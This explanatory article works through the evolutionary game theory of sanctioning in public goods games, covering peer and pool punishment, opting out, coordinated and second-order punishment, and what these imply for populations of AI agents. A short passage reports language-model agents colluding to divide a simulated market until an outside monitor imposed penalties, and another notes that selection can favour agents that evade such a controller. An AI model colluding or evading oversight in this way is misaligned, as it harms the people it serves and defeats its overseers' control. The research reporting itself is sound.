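# Can selection pressure on populations of AI agents evolve stable sanctioning institutions?

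## What do selection, sanctions and stability mean here?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when those with higher payoffs become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price developed it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, with payoffs representing offspring. Traulsen and Hauert's *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) also describes a second interpretation, in which individuals copy others who are doing better, so strategies can spread without births or deaths. In both interpretations, individuals need no foresight or understanding of the game, so the theory applies to software about as readily as to bacteria or people.

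Payoff-driven selection is any process that makes higher-earning strategies more common, whether by reproduction, imitation or training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step towards a better score on a training objective, as the most prominent selection pressure on today's AI systems. Two others could matter more in future. Developers and users may discard agents that perform badly after release, and some development methods copy evolution directly. Vallinder and Hughes (2025) ran an evolutionary experiment of this last kind, summarised in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). They had twelve language-model agents play a giving game, kept the better-scoring half after each game, and let newcomers write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Training counts as payoff-driven selection only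 to the extent that the objective rewards an agent's own earnings, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour towards reward, is similar to copying but not the same.

Suppose the AI agents in a population share a task, and each does better by leaving the work to the others. Sanctions might make them contribute. To sanction, or punish, an agent is to deliberately reduce its payoff in response to its behaviour. A sanctioning institution is a standing arrangement with shared rules on who is sanctioned, who does the sanctioning and who gives up payoff to support it. For such an institution to evolve and persist under selection, punishment must spread while it is still rare, some agents must keep giving up payoff to support it, and it must stay directed at those who shirk. It must also leave the group better off and survive abuse by the enforcers.

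### The public goods game

Most models of this problem start from the public goods game. In a five-agent version, each agent can put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot triples, and all five split it equally whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 5 to 15 and each agent receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one agent free-rides by taking a share without contributing, the pot grows from 4 to 12 and everyone receives 2.4. The four contributors each gain 1.4, while the free-rider gains 2.4. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

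With group size N, multiplier r and contribution c, a contributor gets back rc/N from its own contribution, here 0.6 of 1 unit. Withholding therefore gains an agent 0.4 whatever the other four do, and lowers the group's total payoff by 2. Perc, Jordan and colleagues note in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) that free-riders out-earn contributors whenever r is smaller than N. Still, people who play the game once contribute, on average, about half of what they have. When they play repeatedly, contributions fall, because people who would happily give alongside other givers stop once they see free-riders.

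Some models, such as the one in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010), split each contribution among the other members only, so a contributor gets nothing back from its own unit. With the same five agents and the same multiplier, each agent still earns 2 if all contribute, but a lone free-rider now earns 3 and the contributors 1.25. The gain from withholding rises from 0.4 to 1, which strengthens the incentive to free-ride but leaves the dilemma otherwise the same. The sharing rule does matter when agents can decline to join. If only two take part and share the pot between them, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to its owner, so contributing is profitable, which it never is under the others-only rule.

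### Adding punishment

In peer punishment, individual agents fine one another at their own expense after the pot has paid out. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) adds this to exactly the game above. Each punisher contributes to the pot and fines every free-rider in its group 1, at a cost of 0.3 per fine. The payoffs are as follows.

| Group of five | Free-rider | Contributor who does not punish | Punisher | Group total |
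|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five contributors | – | 2.0 | – | 10.0 |
| One free-rider, four contributors | 2.4 | 1.4 | – | 8.0 |
| One free-rider, three contributors, one punisher | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| One free-rider, one contributor, three punishers | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| One free-rider, four punishers | −1.6 | – | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Five punishers | – | – | 2.0 | 10.0 |

A single punisher is enough to make contributing the better choice for an agent that anticipates the fine, because withholding gains 0.4 but brings a fine of 1. Copying depends instead on how agents' payoffs compare. In the group with one punisher, the free-rider and the ordinary contributors all earn 1.4, so an imitator has no reason to prefer contributing. It does have a reason to avoid punishing, since the punisher earns the least. The free-rider earns less than everyone else only if the group has a second punisher.

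The harder problem is the punisher's own payoff. A punisher earns 1.1, while a contributor who leaves the fining to others earns 1.4. When nobody free-rides, the two earn the same, so the punisher never comes out ahead. An agent that contributes to the pot but not to the cost of enforcement is a second-order free-rider. The lone contributor among three punishers in the table is one, because it benefits from any deterrence the other three provide without sharing that cost. Second-order punishment extends the fines to such agents.

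The last column gives welfare, the group's total payoff after subtracting the costs of punishing and of being punished. Nobody receives the fines, so when four punishers fine one free-rider, the free-rider loses 4 units, the punishers spend 1.2, and the total falls from 8 to 2.8. Punishment raises welfare only if it prevents enough free-riding to make up for such losses.

Under pool punishment, members pay beforehand into a fund that fines free-riders, so they pay even when nobody offends. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying towards a police force and treat such a fund as a rudimentary institution. They point to villages and fisheries that hire an enforcer to guard a shared meadow, irrigation system or stretch of coast. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested both pool and peer punishment in groups of five people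 playing for money. To punish as a peer, a player paid €0.50 for each offender after seeing who had contributed. To support the fund, which the experimenters called "police", a player paid €0.50 before seeing anything, and each non-contributor then lost €1.00 for every player who had paid. When all five contributed, each earned €1.05 for the round under peer punishment, because there was nobody to punish, but only €0.55 if all five had also paid for the police. Pool punishment does make second-order free-riders visible even when everyone contributes, because anybody can check who paid for the police, whereas peer punishment gives no sign of who would have punished an offender.

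Agents can also fine those who contribute, which is called antisocial punishment. If the free-rider in the earlier group with four contributors spends 0.3 to fine one of them, its own payoff drops from 2.4 to 2.1 and its victim's from 1.4 to 0.4. The free-rider's lead over the victim therefore grows from 1.0 to 1.7. Where agents compete to be copied, that larger lead can be worth more than the 0.3. Perc and colleagues report that human players in some societies also punish contributors, more so where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law are weak.

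### How copying works

Payoff-biased imitation means copying another agent's strategy with a probability that rises with its payoff advantage. Sigmund and colleagues use a common form of the rule. Draw two agents at random, *i* and *j*, with average payoffs P*i* and P*j* over many groups. Agent *i* then adopts *j*'s strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-s(P_j-P_i)]}$$

where *s*, the imitation strength, sets how much payoffs count.

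Suppose a contributor earning 1.4 compares itself with a free-rider earning 2.4, and *s* is 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the contributor switches with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. A free-rider making the same comparison would switch to contributing with probability 27%, so agents sometimes copy a strategy that does worse. At *s* = 0.1 the contributor's probability of switching falls to 52%, so the choice is nearly random, and at *s* = 10 it rises above 99.99%. When imitation is very strong, only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the difference. A punisher that trails a non-punishing contributor by 0.3 switches with probability 57% at *s* = 1, but in the limit of strong imitation it always switches, whether it trails by 0.3 or by 30.

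Other rules share the same logic. Hauert and colleagues used a Moran process, in which a copy of one agent, chosen with a probability that rises with its payoff, replaces another agent chosen at random. For very large populations, the standard tool is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share *x* changes at the rate *x*(π − π̄), where π is the strategy's payoff and π̄ is the population's average payoff. The imitation rule above is still commonly used, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) analyses it under the name Fermi imitation.

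Copying alone can't bring back a strategy that has died out, so once every agent uses the same strategy, the population stops changing. Modellers therefore add an exploration rate, the probability that an agent switches to a random strategy regardless of payoff (biologists call it mutation). With exploration, the population keeps changing, and a strategy's long-run share is the fraction of a very long run that the population spends using it. Sigmund and colleagues estimated this share in simulations by averaging over more than ten million updates per player.

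When exploration is rare, long-run shares are easier to calculate because the population is nearly always uniform. Each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. If ρ*A* is the probability that a single agent with strategy A takes over a population with strategy B, and ρ*B* is the probability of the reverse, the long-run share of A is ρ*A*/(ρ*A* + ρ*B*). In the game without punishment, with 100 agents meeting in random groups of five and *s* = 1, free-riders earn about 0.42 more than contributors on average, whatever the mix. A lone free-rider takes over a population of contributors with probability 35%, and the probability of the reverse is about 2 in 10<sup>19</sup>. The long-run share of free-riders is therefore almost 100%, and this is the baseline that any sanctioning arrangement has to change.

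### Three senses of stability

People call an arrangement stable for different reasons, and punishment can pass one test while failing another.

The oldest test is whether a rare newcomer can invade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard definition, that of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Write π(*x*|*y*) for the payoff of strategy *x* against *y*. Strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative μ,

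$$\pi(\sigma|\sigma) > \pi(\mu|\sigma), \quad\text{or}\quad \pi(\sigma|\sigma)=\pi(\mu|\sigma)\ \text{and}\ \pi(\sigma|\mu)>\pi(\mu|\mu).$$

The second clause is meant to rule out drift. A newcomer that earns exactly as much as the residents is not selected against and may spread by luck.

The definition covers games between two players, but the same reasoning applies to groups, and peer punishment fails the test. A population made up entirely of punishers easily repels a lone free-rider, which would earn −1.6. But while there are no free-riders, a lone contributor who does not punish earns 2, as do its copies and everyone else. In a population of 100, it has a one in a hundred chance of taking over by luck alone. Free-riders can invade long before that happens. If punishers make up a share *w* of a large population and the rest contribute without punishing, a newcomer that withholds earns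 2.4 minus an average of 4*w* in fines, against about 2 for everyone else. Withholding therefore earns more once punishers fall below a tenth of the population. The test also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. A population of free-riders passes it, because a lone punisher among them pays for four fines and ends up at −1.6.

The long-run share is a more forgiving test, which an arrangement passes if it occupies most of a very long run, even with interruptions. In one version of the model by Hauert and colleagues, where agents could also stay out of the game, punishers held 72% of the long run even though contributors could drift in. But a share averaged over millions of updates is a poor guide to a population of AI agents whose training stops after a few hundred, because the population may still be in its starting state.

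The last sense of stability is recovery after a breakdown. In the simulations by Hauert and colleagues, the punishers' regime occasionally broke down, and the population oscillated before the punishers returned. Researchers on multi-agent systems measure a similar property called cooperative resilience, the ability to absorb a disruption and then restore performance. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares a disrupted run with an undisturbed one and marks when the disruption begins, when performance is at its worst and when recovery ends. A lost strategy can return only through exploration or if someone reintroduces it by hand, so a training process that has eliminated its last punisher and never explores will not rediscover punishment, however much reward punishing would have earned.

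### Who keeps the rule going

A designer can also impose sanctions from outside, and much recent work on governing AI agents takes this approach. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of language-model firms in a simulated market where each chose how much to produce, and where earlier models had learned to divide the market between them. A monitoring program looked for evidence of collusion in the public record, and a controller applied penalties from a published list. Under this system, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written prohibition in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. But the agents neither set up the controller nor had to maintain it, so the result doesn't show whether they would have sustained one themselves.

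*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares the two arrangements in one simulated marketplace. One condition adapts the outside controller. Another lets agents give up some of their own payoff to punish offenders, or leave the punishing to others.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) is a mixed case. It ran a public goods game with six language-model agents and used an evolutionary search to write their rules. The search settled on an instruction to contribute everything and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. The agents bore the cost of enforcement, but selection acted on the rulebook, which was scored from outside and which the agents could not amend. Groups under the evolved rules scored 0.472 on what the paper calls a stability score, against 0.376 for groups that voted on their own rules. The score combines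 productivity, survival and harm, so it measures performance and matches none of the three senses above. When the experimenters cut the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, the evolved rules still required full contributions and did worse than no rules. The voting groups adapted, but they never proposed that members pay to punish. One of their typical rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions, and Niranjani and colleagues observe that this kind of rule prescribes no enforcement.

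Payoff-driven selection cannot remove an outside controller, because the controller does not compete with the agents to be copied, but it can favour agents that learn to evade the controller. Selection can act directly against a punisher in the population, which in the game above starts with a payoff 0.3 below its non-punishing neighbour's for every free-rider it fines.

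## How can punishers spread when they are rare?

Suppose everyone in a population free-rides and one agent starts to punish. In the five-agent game above, the punisher ends with a payoff of −1.6, the four free-riders it fines end with −0.4 each, and free-riders in other groups earn 0. With an imitation strength of 1, the punisher gives up punishing in about 83% of its comparisons with free-riders, and a free-rider that compares itself with the punisher copies it only 17% of the time.

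Punishers earn more when they are more common. If they make up a share *w* of a large population and the rest free-ride, a punisher earns −1.6 + 3.6*w* on average and a free-rider earns −1.6*w*. Punishers earn more than free-riders only above *w* = 1.6/5.2, or 31%, and below that level selection removes them. In a population of 100, the chance that a single punisher's strategy spreads past this threshold by luck and takes over is about 2 in 10<sup>12</sup>.

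Contributing evolves more easily when the shared pot is more productive. Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game*, simulated 1,024 agents in groups of five, with no way to opt out. Each agent inherited one probability of contributing and another of punishing. When the pot was multiplied by 3, free-riding won at practically every combination they tried of the fine and the punisher's own loss. At 4, agents contributed about 80% of the time where fines were heavy and punishers lost little by imposing them. At 5, they contributed almost everywhere, but a contributor then gets its whole unit back, so there is no longer a dilemma. As a rough guide, contributing earns more than free-riding once the multiplier *r* exceeds 5(1 − β*p*), where *p* is the share of punishers an agent meets and β, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the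 fine. When *p* is near zero, this threshold is about 5 however heavy the fine, so punishment reduces the multiplier needed only where punishers already exist.

### Letting agents stay out

Hauert and colleagues let agents opt out of the game. Each agent invited into a group of five may decline and take a safe income of 1, which is more than the 0 it would get in a group of free-riders but less than the 2 it would get in a group of contributors. Those who accept play among themselves, and if only one agent accepts, it also gets 1. The political scientist James Fowler had proposed the idea in 2005, but in his model a single contributor could run the project alone, and punishers could pick out contributors who don't punish even when there was nobody to punish. Hauert and colleagues dropped both assumptions.

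Without punishers, the population cycles between contributing, free-riding and abstaining. Free-riders out-earn contributors and replace them. With no contributors left to exploit, free-riders earn 0, so agents copy the abstainers, who earn 1. When nearly everyone abstains, the few who still take part meet in small groups, where each unit contributed returns 1 to its contributor in a group of three and 1.5 in a pair. Two contributors who meet earn 2 each, double what abstainers earn, so agents copy them. Groups then grow until free-riding again earns more than contributing.

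Punishers also lose less by fining in small groups, because a pair contains at most one free-rider. A punisher paired with a free-rider earns 0.2, less than the free-rider's 0.5, but two free-riders paired with each other earn 0. A rare punisher therefore earns slightly more than the average free-rider, whereas in groups of five it earned 1.6 less. Among abstainers, punishers have nobody to fine, so they earn exactly what contributors earn and replace abstainers just as easily. They differ from contributors only when free-riders come back, because punishers outcompete returning free-riders, who can exploit contributors.

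Hauert and colleagues calculated the probability that one newcomer takes over a uniform population of 100. A free-rider has an 8% chance of taking over a population of contributors, and an abstainer has a 25% chance of taking over free-riders. A contributor and a punisher each have a 7% chance of taking over abstainers. Contributors and punishers replace one another only by chance, with a probability of 1%. The probability of any other takeover is negligible.

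These few numbers are enough to recover the long-run shares. Over a long run the population must enter each uniform state as often as it leaves it. Writing *P*, *C*, *A* and *F* for the shares of punishers, contributors, abstainers and free-riders,

$$0.25F = 0.08C,\qquad (0.07+0.07)A = 0.25F,\qquad 0.01P = 0.07A + 0.01C.$$

So *F* is 0.32*C*, *A* is 0.57*C* and *P* is 5*C*. This puts punishers at about 73%, within rounding of the published 72%. Punishers dominate because the transition into their state is seven times as likely as the transition out. In a population of 1,000, the probability of the transition out falls to 0.1%, the chance that a newcomer with no advantage takes over.

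| Long-run share, population of 100 | Punishers | Contributors | Abstainers | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine abstainers | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| Voluntary, no punishment | – | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |

When participation in the game is compulsory, contributors who don't punish drift into a population of punishers. Free-riders then replace the contributors, and no strategy can displace the free-riders. Hauert and colleagues started one simulation of this game with only punishers, and free-riders still took over.

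Fining abstainers as well makes established punishers harder to displace, but it also makes it harder for them to spread when they are rare. The first punishers must give up some of their own payoff to fine all the abstainers around them, so their chance of taking over an abstaining population drops from 7% to 0.5%. As a result, the population spends more time abstaining and free-riding.

All these shares assume that agents seldom explore, though simulations with exploration rates of around one in a hundred still fit the calculation. At much higher rates, punishers can prevail even in the compulsory game, because random exploration keeps producing free-riders, and their presence stops contributors who don't punish from undermining the punishers.

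### What kind of exit works

The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd objected that the result depends on the kind of project. In *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?* (2009), they varied the payoffs and found that the option to abstain helps punishers only under certain conditions. One condition is that abstainers do not receive the benefit. Raiders can refuse to share stolen cattle with people who stayed at home, but defending a village protects everyone in it. If abstainers receive the benefit as well as their safe income, abstaining becomes the best way to free-ride.

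Free-riders must also give something up by joining, which in the model is the safe income of 1. If they could earn that income while waiting for their share of the pot, a population of free-riders would do as well as a population of abstainers, and nobody would have a reason to leave. Finally, contributing must be worthwhile even in a small group. Two contributors in the model earn 2 each, the same as five do. If the project were an irrigation canal that needed four workers, two contributors among abstainers would lose their units and earn −1, and contributing could not restart.

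So the result holds for projects that small groups can carry out, whose benefits the participants can keep to themselves, and where an agent does worse by joining and shirking than by staying out. A team of AI agents that splits the fee for a job could meet all of these conditions. Agents that depend on the same overloaded server could not, because none of them can opt out of benefiting when the others limit their use. Hauert and colleagues concede a similar limit, giving the climate as an example of a public good that nobody can opt out of.

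Abstainers may also affect those who stay. A patient who turns to private medicine shortens the public queue, while an expert who leaves a group takes knowledge away from it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) added this effect to the model in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, keeping the same fine and multiplier and using the imitation rule with *s* = 1. When abstainers earn 1 and have no effect on the pot, the punishers' long-run share is 86%. It rises to 88% if each abstainer adds 1 to the pot. If each takes 1 away, it falls to 13%, and the abstainers' share is 85%. The first abstainers to return as contributors then gain too little, because two contributors in a group with three abstainers earn 0.5 each, half of what an abstainer earns.

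Helpful abstainers can hurt punishers more than harmful ones do if the safe income is lower. At a safe income of 0.5, punishers again hold 86% of the population when abstainers have no effect, but they vanish and free-riders take over completely when each abstainer adds 1 unit for the others to share. With two abstainers in a group of five, the three free-riders share 2 units and earn 0.67 each, which is more than the abstainers' 0.5. Abstainers can then no longer displace free-riders, so the cycle stops with everyone free-riding. Across 10,000 random sets of parameters, Song and colleagues found that punishers almost always stayed near zero when the payoff from abstaining was negative. The exceptions come mostly from harmful abstainers, who push the payoff from mutual free-riding even lower than that.

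*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) modeled groups that also compete with one another, and found that an exit option raised contributions only in relatively large groups and only for some exit payoffs. This fits the arithmetic above, since a small group gains little from shrinking.

Another reason for doubt is that the four strategies used here leave out others, such as abstainers who fine contributors. García and Traulsen (2025) warn in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the choice of strategies can change the outcome of such models.

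### Punishing only in company

In the models with an exit, a fine lowers the offender's payoff but does not change what the offender does next. It might do so if the same group plays again. Suppose the lone punisher, at −1.6 after the first round, frightens its four free-riders into contributing in the second. Everyone in the group then earns 2, which brings the punisher's total to 0.4. The punisher still does worse than its four companions, who have 1.6, but better than free-riders in groups without a punisher, who have 0. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, derives the conditions under which punishers make up their losses in this way and argues that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from settings that meet them.

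In a bigger group, a lone punisher usually loses more by punishing than it gains. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, based their solution on anthropologists' accounts of small societies, where people gossip before they punish, act together, and hold back if too few would join in. Their model puts 18 agents in a group for 25 rounds on average. Some are punishers and the rest are ordinary agents. At the start, each punisher gives up some of its payoff to signal that it is willing to punish, then counts the signals. If at least τ other members have signalled, the punishers contribute and punish whoever doesn't. Otherwise, they free-ride and punish nobody. Ordinary agents free-ride until they are first punished, then contribute for as long as the punishing continues. Agents of either type fail to contribute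 a tenth of the times they should.

A member loses *c* by contributing and 1.5*c* by signalling. In the more favourable version, each contribution produces a benefit of 4*c* that all 18 members share. An offender loses 1.5*c* when the punishers fine it. The important assumption is that punishing is safer when there are more punishers, because a heavily outnumbered offender is unlikely to hurt anyone. With *m* punishers, each loses 1.5*c*/*m*² per offender, for a combined loss of 1.5*c*/*m*. A lone punisher loses 1.5*c* per offender, whereas each of four punishers loses about 0.09*c*.

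If the threshold is three others and a group has exactly four punishers, each punisher loses about 3.1*c* in the first round, mostly from signalling and fining the 14 ordinary agents. From the second round nearly everyone contributes, and each punisher gains about 2.4*c* a round, so over the expected 24 further rounds it finishes about 54*c* ahead. A punisher who acted alone in the same group would lose about 28*c* in the first round and never recover, because it would keep bearing the full burden of punishing every lapse and gain only 0.15*c* a round.

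If any of the four had not signalled, the other three would not have punished and the group would have stayed uncooperative. Each punisher's willingness decides the outcome only in a group that exactly meets the threshold. With fewer punishers, each of them loses some payoff by signalling. With more, any one of them could stop and still benefit from the others' enforcement. Selection favours punishers only if groups at the threshold are common enough for the gains there to outweigh the losses in other groups.

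When punishers are rare and groups form at random, a punisher almost never has enough other punishers in its group to benefit from punishing. Coordination cuts a lone punisher's loss from 28*c* to 1.5*c*, but punishers still die out because they nearly always take that loss. To let punishers invade, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles add assortment, a tendency for agents to share a group with their own type. They set it at 0.07, a rough estimate of relatedness within human foraging groups. If each of the other 17 members is independently a punisher with probability 7%, a rare punisher has at least three others in its group about 11% of the time. It gains about 54*c* in those groups, which easily outweighs losing 1.5*c* in the remaining 89%.

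In the full model, too, punishers can spread when rare at thresholds of one, two or three others, and they then settle into a stable mixture with ordinary agents. At a threshold of three, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring, but selection cannot move a population from a low threshold to a high one. If the benefit is 2*c* instead of 4*c*, rare punishers cannot spread at any threshold, but they can persist at some thresholds if they start out common.

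The mechanism depends on honest signals. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore test a liar, which signals, contributes in the first round to avoid punishment, and never punishes. Liars can trigger enforcement by others without sharing the burden, and they spread if signalling lowers their payoff only slightly. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.5*c* keeps them out, because this loss exceeds what a liar gains in the first round. An announcement such as "I will punish" would not meet this condition, because making it takes nothing from the sender's payoff. Agents that never signal or punish, but contribute as soon as they see enough signals, do spread. They replace the ordinary agents and leave the share of punishers about the same.

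The falling cost of punishment matters as much as the signalling. If the total cost of fining an offender did not fall as more punishers joined in, punishers would have to be far more common before selection favoured them. When the cost does fall, punishers can also invade in groups of 72, and with less assortment, if the benefit is somewhat larger relative to the cost. Increasing returns in the joint project itself can also help. *Increasing returns to scale* (2016) modelled these returns in a finite population of contributors, free-riders and punishers. Free-riders began to lose ground once the coefficient of increasing returns reached about 1.3, and they were almost certain to die out at 1.6. However, coordinated punishment remains vulnerable to retaliation. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) found that it fails to spread if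 free-riders can fine contributors.

Both routes work because the first punishers avoid most of the punishing. With an exit, punishers arrive when few free-riders are left to fine. With coordination, free-riders are still common, but punishers wait to fine them until there are enough punishers. The exit route works without memory, messages or relatives, but the population has to collapse into free-riding and then abstention before punishers can spread. Coordination avoids the collapse but requires repeated play, costly signals, offenders who respond to fines, and some way for punishers to find each other. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider their coordination model the more realistic account of human cooperation. For AI agents, the choice of route depends more on how the designer sets up the interaction. For instance, assortment would not require kinship, because a designer could place copies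 of the same agent in one group.

### An exit also makes institutions cheaper

The option not to take part also helps when an institution imposes the fines. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki et al., 2012) models an authority that has a penalty budget of *I* per participant and divides the total among the free-riders. Contributing costs an agent 1, and its contribution is shared among the other participants only. Suppose *I* is 0.25 and all five agents take part. A single free-rider is fined the whole budget of 1.25, which is more than the 1 it saved by not contributing. But if all five free-ride, each is fined only 0.25, so each is still better off not contributing.

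In a compulsory game, this budget can therefore keep a population of contributors contributing, but it can't get a population of free-riders to start. That requires *I* above 1, enough to make withholding unprofitable for all five agents at once. If agents can decline to join, any *I* above 0.2 is enough. Agents pay a fee of 0.5 to join, so those in a group of free-riders end up at −0.75, and they leave for the 0 they get by abstaining. Contributors can then return, earning 1.5 each among themselves, and the authority only has to punish the occasional offender. In general, the option to abstain lowers the required budget per participant from *c* to *c*/*n*, where *n* is the group size, so the reduction is greater in larger groups.

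Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, analyzed all the cases and found that whenever the compulsory game can end in either full contribution or full free-riding, the voluntary game ends in full contribution from any starting point, provided that agents occasionally explore. The option to abstain helps rewards much less than it helps punishment, and rewards must still reach 1 per participant to get everyone contributing. Reaching full contribution may take a while, since the population can swing sharply between abstaining, free-riding and contributing before it settles.

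In both papers, a central authority imposes the fines and everyone who joins must pay the entry fee, so no participant can leave the cost of enforcement to the others. Selection never acts on the authority itself, so the saving applies to an institution that someone has already set up.

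## What stops members from leaving the cost of enforcement to others?

When no free-riders are left, punishers can disappear from the population by chance. In the compulsory five-agent game, free-riding becomes advantageous again once punishers make up less than a tenth of the population. If one agent in a population of 100 stops punishing, its strategy has about a 1 in 90 chance of spreading that far before it dies out. But such agents keep appearing, and after 200 of them, there is about a 90% chance that at least one's strategy has spread far enough for free-riders to return.

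Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, point out that a regime may last longer if a few free-riders survive, because when they offend, others can see who punishes and who doesn't. This helps punishers only if someone also fines the second-order free-riders, who leave punishment to others. Otherwise, punishers fall further behind them with every offence.

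### Punishing those who don't punish

One remedy is to punish members who don't punish free-riders, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They first considered punishers who punish only free-riders. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise, such punishers may increase at first if they gain more from punishing than they lose, but they can't exceed a modest share of the population, because contributors who don't punish exploit them. Boyd and Richerson then considered a "moralistic" strategy, which contributes and punishes both free-riders and anyone who fails to punish. Once this strategy is common, it can resist both free-riders and contributors who don't punish, provided that the punishment is severe enough.

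The fines used earlier would easily be large enough to deter moralists from leaving enforcement to others. Suppose a free-rider joins four moralists and one of them declines to fine it. That moralist saves 0.3 but loses 3, because the other three each fine it 1. An agent that refuses to fine the moralist who declined is in the same position, so the strategy needs no separate rule for third-order or fourth-order free-riders.

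But second-order punishment doesn't select for good rules, because the same fines would support almost any rule. If moralists required every member to destroy 1 unit instead of contributing it, a member who refused would save 1 and lose 4. Each member would end up with −1, and nobody could do better by disobeying alone. The multiplier, which determines whether contributing does any good, doesn't affect this comparison.

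Robert Axelrod tested a similar idea by simulation in 1986. His 20 agents had two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight possible values from 0 to 1. An agent that defected gained 3 and took 1 from every other agent. Each time an agent could defect, it first learned the probability *S*, which varied at random, that any given agent would see it. It defected if its boldness exceeded *S*. An agent that saw a defection punished the defector with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, losing 2 to make the defector lose 9. After every four rounds, the highest scorers left two copies each and the lowest scorers left none.

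In this basic version, vengefulness brings losses and no reward, and the norm against defecting tends to collapse. Axelrod then added a "metanorm" that let agents punish anyone who saw a defection and ignored it. The probability of being seen, *S*, and the terms of punishment were the same as for a defector. The norm held in all five runs of this version, each 100 generations long.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued.

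Suppose every agent is fully vengeful. A defector gains 3 and every other agent loses 1, which puts the defector 4 ahead. It can expect to lose 171*S* in fines from the other 19 agents, and each of them can expect to lose 2*S* by fining it. Defecting therefore gives an advantage only if *S* is below 4/169, or 2.4%. Hardly anyone sees the defections that remain, and an agent that ignores one is just as unlikely to be seen doing so. If *S* is below about 1%, ignoring a defection saves 2 units, which is more than the expected fines for ignoring it. The simulated agents can't limit themselves to defections this unlikely to be seen, because the lowest boldness above 0 is 1/7. They mostly stop defecting altogether, and vengefulness then drifts until it is too low to deter the next bold agent.

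Axelrod's result also depended heavily on his settings. When Galan and Izquierdo reduced the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%, the norm collapsed much sooner, because vengefulness had longer to drift before a new defector appeared. Cutting both the fine for not punishing a defector and the punisher's loss from imposing that fine to a tenth also made the norm collapse quickly. They considered these lower values more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at those who kept quiet. Replacing Axelrod's selection rule with random pairwise tournaments made collapse almost certain in the long run.

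Raising the reward for defection from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. Agents took slightly larger risks, so others saw more defections and had more chances to catch anyone who let one go unpunished. A stronger incentive to defect can therefore make a norm last longer, because agents keep enforcing it.

Even this result depends on the assumption in Axelrod's model that a single trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing agents that ignore defectors, so no agent can do the first without the second. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could survive in the long run if the two kinds of punishment could evolve separately.

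### Paying in advance

Pool punishment exposes second-order free-riders even when no one commits an offence. Sigmund and colleagues had it compete with peer punishment in a population of 100 agents. The agents play the five-agent game under the others-only rule, with the multiplier still at 3 and abstainers still receiving a safe income of 1. A pool-punisher contributes 1 to the common pot and 0.7 to the punishment fund, and every offender loses 0.7 for each member who contributed to the fund. A peer punisher loses 0.7 each time it fines a free-rider 0.7.

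If everyone pays into the fund, each member nets 1.3. The table shows a single newcomer's payoff in that population, depending on whom the fund fines.

| Newcomer among pool-punishers earning 1.3 | Fund fines free-riders only | Fund fines everyone who hasn't paid |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who doesn't punish | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Peer punisher | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Free-rider | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Abstainer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

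When the fund fines only free-riders, a contributor who doesn't pay into the fund saves 0.7 and loses nothing, so selection replaces the pool-punishers straight away. They earn less than this contributor even in a peaceful population, where peer punishers would disappear only by drift. With second-order fines, the same contributor saves 0.7 but loses 2.8. It ends up worse off than a free-rider, which pays the same fine but hasn't contributed to the pot. No newcomer earns as much as the pool-punishers, so none can spread, even by drift.

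Sigmund and colleagues calculated the long-run shares for very strong imitation and very rare exploration.

| Strategies available besides contributing, free-riding and abstaining | Second-order fines | Pool-punishers | Peer punishers | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool punishment | No | 14% | – | 86% |
| Pool punishment | Yes | 100% | – | 0% |
| Peer punishment | No or yes | – | 94% | 6% |
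| Both | No | 0.3% | 95% | 5% |
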